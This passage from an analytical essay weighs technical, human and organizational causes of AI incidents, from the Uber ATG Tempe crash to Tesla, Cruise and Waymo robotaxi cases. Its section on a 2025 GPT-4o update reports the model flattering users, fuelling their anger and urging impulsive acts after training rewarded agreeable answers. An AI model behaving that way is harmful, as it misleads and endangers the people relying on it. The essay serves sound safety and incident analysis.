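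Reason made the same point in 1990 about well-protected technologies, where a single fault could seldom cause a disaster. Early steam boilers presumably had fewer layers of protection, so one fault was more likely to cause an accident. Because AI developers adopted layered safeguards from the start, even the first serious AI accidents may have mixed causes.

This seems to be the best argument for the simultaneity view, but it applies only to serious accidents. Most of ATG's software errors may have been purely technical events that a driver corrected. The argument also depends on the safeguard being present, because an AI system that acts with nobody watching could do serious harm through a technical fault alone.

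### Were the causes separate?

Both views involve sorting causes into types and determining when each type appears. A third position is that the technical, human and organizational causes in Tempe were too closely connected to treat separately.

The Conversation's *Boeing crashes and Uber collision show passenger safety relies on corporate promises* comes close to this position. The article, by researchers who study how people and technologies interact, blames both Herzberg's death and the March 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 Max in Ethiopia on regulators and industry experts who overlooked the risks of such interactions.

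Some histories of safety describe a separate age focused on interactions. *The third age of human factors* (Hollnagel, 2009) describes a shift from treating the human as a separate part to treating a system's performance as the result of interdependent parts. ARPANSA's "holistic" age is based on the same idea.

The one-second delay in ATG's software is a good example of such a connection. The software withheld hard braking partly to give the driver time to take over. This delay was a technical choice, but it made sense only if the driver was watching the road, which depended on how well the company supervised its drivers. The NTSB drew a similar connection when it wrote that "technical complexities" had led ATG to remove or weaken some safeguards, which made the removal of the second operator "even more significant".

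*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* describes a method for examining these connections. It treats anything that steers a process as a controller, which can be a program or a person. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate model of it. Accidents often happen when the model doesn't match reality. The table applies the last two conditions to Tempe and treats ATG's managers as a controller too. The assumptions in the last column are inferred from how each controller behaved.

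| Controller | What it could observe | What it apparently assumed |
|---|---|---|
| ATG's software | The road, but apparently not where the driver was looking | The driver would take over in an emergency |
| Vasquez | The road, if she looked up, and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | The car would cope without her |
| ATG's managers | Video of every driver, which they rarely watched | Drivers were mostly watching the road |

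Each controller relied on another without checking that it was doing its part. The software had no apparent way to check, but Vasquez and the managers could have checked and seldom did.

These connections also make it harder to say what share of accidents is technical. Suppose that a test car's software makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles, and that the driver is inattentive during 10 percent of them. If a crash requires both, there will be 10 crashes per million miles. Engineers then make the software ten times more reliable, but drivers come to trust it and are inattentive during 30 percent of errors. Crashes fall to 3 per million miles, a reduction of 70 percent instead of the 90 percent the engineers might have expected.

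In this invented example, every crash before and after the improvement involves both a software error and an inattentive driver, so neither cause has become more common relative to the other, even though the technology has matured a great deal. The progression view works best when different accidents have different causes, so that one cause's share of the total can grow as another's shrinks. It works less well when causes have to combine to produce an accident.

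The third position also has limits, because connected causes can still be separable. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash even with the same software and managers, so it still makes sense to assess the driver's part separately. *Unsafe at any AUC* emphasizes disasters in which every component works as intended. Tempe does not fit that description well, because the software misclassified a pedestrian, even though it followed its rules, and the driver was not doing her job.

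Interactions are also easy to find after any accident, so finding them in Tempe proves little. The position is more useful when it leads to a testable prediction, such as that drivers pay less attention as software improves. Research on complacency supports this prediction in general, but nobody has published a test of it on ATG's drivers.

Even the number of layers depends on the analyst. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) lists four failures in Tempe: those of the AI component, the workflow, the human-machine interface, and the human. It classifies the driver's opportunity to watch a video as an interface failure, but another analyst could as easily call it a failure of supervision.

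### Which remedies would have worked soonest

The quickest remedies in Tempe were organizational, though the order of the ages suggests starting with the machine and turning later to the people and the organization. ATG could have put a second operator back in the car on the next shift, and supervisors could have started watching the videos the same week. The software that ATG says would have recognized Herzberg dates from six months after the crash. Volvo's automatic braking did not work alongside ATG's system until road testing resumed, nine months after the crash.

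A second operator might also have helped with undiscovered problems. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) cites reports implying that two operators would have avoided the crash, with one watching the road while the other kept up with Slack. That claim is too confident because nobody has tested it, but the general point is sound. An alert person can respond to many kinds of error, whereas teaching the software that pedestrians jaywalk helps only with jaywalkers.

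*Unsafe at any AUC* cites research on organizations that stay safe with unreliable equipment by actively managing its limitations. In Dobbe's example from aviation, AI weather forecasts can be wrong without making flights unsafe, because new measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

A technical remedy such as a software correction works on every car and every shift, and boredom does not affect it. Technical remedies are also easier to check than human or organizational ones. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Hollnagel as saying that we can have some confidence in assessments of technical systems, but less in assessments of human factors or organizations. Engineers can measure on a test track how hard a car brakes, but it may take years to find out whether a new safety department works.

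The NTSB suggested that ATG's organizational changes could bring the most benefit in the long term, but this was its judgment rather than a measured result. ATG changed its software, staffing, supervision and test speed before it resumed road testing, so we cannot tell from its later record which change helped most. The case still gives some reason to think that a new technology needs organizational remedies early, because its technical parts are unreliable, even though these remedies came last in the three ages.

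### Could the NTSB have blamed only the software?

Accident investigators have changed since the age of steam, so AI accidents are hard to compare with older ones. The NTSB's team for Tempe included specialists in vehicles, highways, human performance, company operations and onboard recorders, so someone was responsible for examining the driver and the company regardless of what the software had done. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) recommends this approach for AI in general and praises air crash investigators for tracing problems at every level of a system, "from technological to regulatory".

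An investigator in the technical age would have looked for what ARPANSA calls the "broken part", but there was none in Tempe. According to Just Auto's summary of the NTSB's preliminary report, the self-driving system was operating normally and had shown no fault messages. The brakes and tires were sound too. Such an investigator might well have cleared the car and blamed the driver or Herzberg. Finding the technical faults required the more modern idea that a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still be dangerous.

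In principle, a modern investigator could still conclude that a crash had purely technical causes. In this case, the NTSB ruled out the driver's experience, fatigue and impairment as factors. If two alert operators had been watching the road and the software had suddenly steered the car into a pedestrian, the agency would probably have ruled out inattention as well.

Excluding the company would have been much harder. People at ATG wrote, tested and approved the software, so an investigator can turn almost any technical fault into a finding about management. The NTSB did this with the misclassification of Herzberg when it found that ATG had not adequately managed the risk. ARPANSA considers this typical of the organizational age, in which safety managers see technical failures and human errors more as consequences than as causes.

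This makes the crash weaker evidence for simultaneity. In the earlier example, the progression view predicted that 30 of the first 100 serious accidents would have mixed causes. Suppose the simultaneity view predicts 90.

- If investigators always identify the causes correctly, a mixed accident is three times as likely under simultaneity as under progression (90 against 30).
- Suppose instead that they also report human or organizational causes in 80 percent of the purely technical accidents. Under progression, they would report mixed causes in 30 + (0.8 × 70) = 86 accidents.
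- Under simultaneity, they would report them in 90 + (0.8 × 10) = 98. A mixed verdict is now only about 1.1 times as likely under simultaneity, so it is hardly evidence at all.

An error rate of 80 percent is probably too high for Tempe, because much of the evidence there did not depend on the investigators' theories. A camera recorded where Vasquez was looking, and nobody disputes that she was alone in the car. These facts are enough to refute the strict claim that early AI accidents have only technical causes, with human and organizational causes appearing only once the technology has matured.

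They cannot show that AI differs from older technologies in this respect, because early boiler explosions may have had equally mixed causes that nobody thought to record. To find out, historians would have to reinvestigate those explosions with modern methods, where enough evidence survives about the stoker's fatigue and the owner's neglect.

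## Do other AI incidents show the same mixture?

The mixture of causes in Tempe could be typical of AI incidents or peculiar to one poorly run test program. The table compares the Tempe crash with five other incidents, chosen because each has a detailed published account, regardless of its findings. Two involve Tesla owners who were using driver assistance, and two involve driverless taxis from Cruise and Waymo. In the fifth, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

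| Incident | Technical | Human | Organizational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016: a Tesla hits a truck | The system could not detect crossing traffic | The truck driver did not yield, and the Tesla driver was inattentive | Weak. Tesla let drivers use the system on unsuitable roads |
| Culver City, California, 2018: a Tesla hits a fire truck | The system detected the fire truck half a second before impact | The driver was inattentive | Very weak. It appears only through the system's design |
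| San Francisco, 2023: a Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian | The software lost track of her and misread the impact | Another driver hit her first, and remote staff connected too late | Cruise had removed its safety drivers, probably too early |
| Austin, Texas, 2026: a Waymo robotaxi passes a school bus | Not yet determined | A remote worker gave the car a wrong answer | Not yet determined. Waymo had refused to stop driving at school times |
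| ChatGPT, 2025: an update flatters users | Training rewarded agreeable answers | The people approving the release discounted testers' doubts | OpenAI had no test for flattery before release |

The last column is the least certain because only the Cruise and OpenAI accounts cover the company in detail, and in both cases the company wrote or paid for the underlying investigation.

### Two Teslas and their drivers

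On 7 May 2016, a truck near Williston turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. He was using Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), he and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond.

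Tesla had not designed the car to detect traffic crossing its path, so the car neither warned the driver nor braked. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, found that none had designed automatic braking for this situation, and closed its inquiry without finding a defect. The technical cause was therefore a known limitation rather than a malfunction.

The NTSB named two human failures together as the probable cause. The truck driver did not yield, and the Tesla driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. In 37 minutes of driving with Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the steering wheel for only 25 seconds.

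The NTSB put the truck driver's failure to yield first among the causes of the Williston crash and listed flaws in how Autopilot checked on the car's driver as a contributing factor. Raji and Dobbe, who discuss Williston alongside Tempe, claim that the NTSB's probable cause in both cases focused on a lack of adequate safety measures. They also describe a "bewildered and terrified" driver, although investigators found no sign that he knew a crash was coming.

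Tesla's part in the crash is harder to assess. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autopilot only on limited-access highways, but they could also turn it on elsewhere, including on the road where this driver died. The NTSB criticized that design but did not examine how Tesla managed safety, although it later examined how ATG did. It also depended on Tesla for the car's data, because nobody else had a tool to read it.

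The second crash happened on 22 January 2018, eight weeks before Tempe. A fire truck with flashing lights was stopped across a carpool lane in Culver City. A Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle toward it at about 21 mph. When that vehicle moved aside, Autopilot no longer detected anything ahead and accelerated toward the 80 mph the driver had set. The car hit the fire truck at 31 mph, but nobody reported an injury.

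The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* found that the car detected the fire truck 0.49 seconds before impact and that its automatic braking never activated. The driver said he was drinking coffee and eating a bagel and never saw the fire truck. An attentive driver would probably have had room to stop, since the recorded speeds imply that the fire truck was still over 100 feet away when the vehicle ahead moved aside. A car at 21 mph needs roughly 65 feet to stop, including the distance it travels during a 1.5-second reaction time.

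Autopilot had not detected his hands on the wheel for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. It gave no warning in that time because Tesla had set the limit at 10 minutes for speeds below 25 mph. Like ATG's one-second delay, the limit worked as designed. This time the NTSB included Autopilot's design in the probable cause instead of listing it as a contributing factor.

The NTSB's report on the Culver City crash is only 14 pages long and contains little about Tesla as a company, but one detail is suggestive. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to monitor drivers' attention more effectively, and by August 2019 Tesla was the only one that had not replied.

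The NTSB was more explicit about the company's role after a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, where another Tesla went under a truck's trailer. It again named both drivers, but it also listed "the company's failure to limit the use of the system" to suitable conditions. After the Williston crash, it had described much the same problem as a feature of the car. The NTSB probably changed its wording because it had recommended such limits in 2017, so Tesla had already been warned. Investigators may therefore recognize an organizational cause only after a similar accident has happened more than once.

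### A robotaxi with no safety driver

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street there against the signal, and she ended up in the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped with her underneath, and then pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from a two-part investigation report that Cruise commissioned.

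The software failed at several points:

- While the woman was crossing its lane, the car sped up by 8 mph because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived.
- The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that they might collide.
- It lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking at that moment would have avoided her completely.
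- It mistook the impact for a side collision and began to pull over 0.05 seconds after it had stopped.

In Tempe, ATG's software discarded Herzberg's tracking history. Cruise's software also behaved as if it had no record of a pedestrian it had been tracking for over half a minute. The investigators Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure, which again suggests that the system worked as designed in a situation its designers had not planned for. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

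Remote assistance contractors in Arizona might still have helped. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear that it had hit someone, but by then it was already pulling over. The car did not request their input before it moved, so at best they could have shortened the dragging. There is no indication that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services, who learned of the crash from a bystander.

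Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and that one could have stopped the robotaxi from dragging the pedestrian. That seems right, because a person in the car would have known it had just run someone over. Cruise also had earlier warnings, because its robotaxis had repeatedly obstructed emergency responders. Koopman's claim that business and publicity drove the decision is more speculative, because he cites no evidence of how Cruise made it.

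Most of the criticism of Cruise as an organization concerns what it did after the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met with regulators, but it did not volunteer the information. California suspended its permits three weeks after the crash, and the chief executive resigned. The failure to disclose may reveal something about the company's culture, but it cannot have caused the woman's injuries. An analysis that listed it among the causes of the crash would overstate the organization's role.

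The underlying report also excluded safety engineering from its scope and attributed Cruise's trouble with regulators to poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. Koopman advises readers to assume that the report presents Cruise as favorably as possible. A company in this position might prefer an organizational explanation because it can replace its leaders much faster than it can make its cars safe.

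### Does the human layer disappear or move?

An incident in Austin shows that remote staff can make a mistake much like a driver's. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

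The car had been the first vehicle to stop. Four others passed the bus while the car waited, and a fifth followed it. All five were passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people, so a human driver would not necessarily have behaved better.

The worker's job also differed from that of Vasquez, who had to notice a danger by herself after a long uneventful drive. The worker received a specific question just when the answer mattered, so automation complacency explains Vasquez's inattention better than it explains the worker's wrong answer. The worker might have had a poor view, too little time or inadequate training, but the NTSB has not published an explanation. It's also unclear why the car accepted the answer while the stop arms were still extended.

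Waymo's management may also have contributed. Officials in Austin had asked the company to stop driving while students travel to and from school. Topka, the director of defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo by email whether it had done so, mentioning a letter that cited 19 incidents. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it considered its software corrections sufficient. The January incident happened at about 7:55 a.m., so agreeing would presumably have prevented it. However, the same is true of almost any restriction on where or when a car drives, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

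Remote staff can also improve the outcome. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a student in Santa Monica, California. The car was traveling at 17 mph as it approached, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not give its speed at impact. The student had entered the road between two vehicles in a line of traffic, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. She reported minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote worker called the emergency services before directing it to the curb. Cruise's car had moved by itself, and the company's remote staff seem not to have called anyone.

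With some systems, remote staff may do more than answer questions. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, mentions a Tesla crash report that classifies one incident as a remote operator collision. Removing the driver therefore shifts the human role to remote staff, who may be hundreds of miles away, and to the engineers who decide when the car should ask for help. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote staff.

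### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change mainly to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer's reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

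OpenAI's procedures did not catch the problem. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its checks before release measured it. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The causes were mixed here too, but differently from those in Tempe. Vasquez failed to notice a danger, whereas the testers closest to the model noticed something but their employer gave more weight to the numbers. The human failure was a management decision, so it is hard to separate from the organizational one. The case is closer to Robbie Miller's warning at ATG, except that OpenAI describes the doubts about its model as subjective and fairly vague.

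The account comes from people who knew the system, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it. The company also called its explanation of the training an "early assessment", so it is uncertain exactly how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### Incidents attributed to software alone

Several of Waymo's recalls, in which the company corrected software already on the road, are the best candidates for a purely technical explanation. One concerned robotaxis that had passed school buses in the fall of 2025. Waymo gave the explanation in a form it filled out for NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

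Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. Waymo corrected the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

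This account includes no mistake by a remote worker or failing by management. As in OpenAI's account, a change that seemed acceptable had a bad effect in combination with something else. But the form is only four pages long, and the field for a "description of the cause" is blank. It does not explain why Waymo's testing missed the problem, or why the cars kept driving near schools for the eight weeks between the first known incident and the end of the update. An investigator might find good answers to both questions, or an organizational cause.

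Two NHTSA notices from 2026 are even shorter. One concerns software that may let a Waymo car drive into standing water on faster roads, and the other concerns software that may let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. NHTSA attributes both problems to the software. Yet Waymo's interim remedies were to tighten its weather restrictions and limit freeway driving, which are decisions about where and when to run the cars. Whether Waymo should have made those decisions sooner depends on what it knew about these weaknesses, which the notices do not cover.

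Later events have weakened the explanation for the school bus incidents. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as writing in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. If the update removed the defect that Waymo described, the defect may have been real but cannot explain most of these incidents.

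The rest could still be technical, for example because the update was incomplete or the software had a second defect, but at least one of them, the Austin incident, involved a human error. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Until then, the recall is the closest case in this group to a purely technical one, though it is doubtful that it was purely technical.

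### Counting incidents

A large sample of incidents would be better evidence than a handful of cases, but only if someone had sorted them by technical, human and organizational cause. Analysts may instead sort robotaxi crashes by who was at fault. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites a March 2025 analysis by the news site Ars Technica, which found that human drivers had caused the vast majority of Waymo's reported crashes.

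That finding is relevant to whether Waymo's cars are safe, but it is little help in identifying technical, human and organizational causes. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a nonexistent hazard and is hit from behind, this kind of count may list the other driver as at fault. ATG's record of rear-end crashes has the same limitation.

Raji and Dobbe address the question more directly, writing that reported causes are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction". But they chose their cases to illustrate particular safety problems, and some are not accidents, including a privacy lawsuit against Netflix and an IBM cancer treatment tool that a hospital abandoned before any physician trusted it with patients. Their examples show that some failures have causes beyond the technology, but cannot show what proportion do.

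Two biases would also affect any such proportion. Serious incidents are more likely to receive a long investigation, and long investigations find more layers of causes. Minor incidents often leave only a short report, which may record only the visible malfunction.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, 100 serious and 900 minor. More than one layer contributed to 80 of the serious incidents and 360 of the minor ones, or 44 percent of the total. Investigators find every layer in the serious incidents, but for the minor incidents that had a second layer, only one in ten of the short reports includes it.

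- Someone who reads only the long investigations will conclude that 80 percent of incidents have mixed causes.
- Someone who counts all 1,000 reports will find 80 + 36 = 116 mixed incidents, or about 12 percent.

Both figures are far from the true one, and collecting more reports of the same kind would not help.

OpenAI's update shows how much the length of an account can matter. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, which said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison criticized that post as "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed within days (Willison, 2025). Only the longer account describes the missing test and the decision to release the model despite the testers' doubts. A database that recorded only the first explanation would probably classify the incident as a training error.

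An investigation's findings also depend on what the investigators set out to determine. NHTSA examined whether Tesla's systems had a defect after the Williston crash and closed its inquiry without finding one. The NTSB investigated the same crash and faulted both drivers and the design of Autopilot. Both agencies could be right, because a system can work as its manufacturer intended and still encourage people to misuse it.

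Some of the difference between serious and minor incidents may still be real, since a serious accident usually requires several safeguards to fail. Nobody was hurt in the Culver City or Austin incidents, yet the NTSB found a remote worker's mistake in Austin and more than a software fault in Culver City. The agency did not pick these cases at random, though. Culver City was one of several crashes involving Autopilot that it investigated, and Austin followed a series of similar reports. To estimate how often minor incidents have purely technical causes, investigators would have to examine a random sample of them as thoroughly as they examine fatal crashes.
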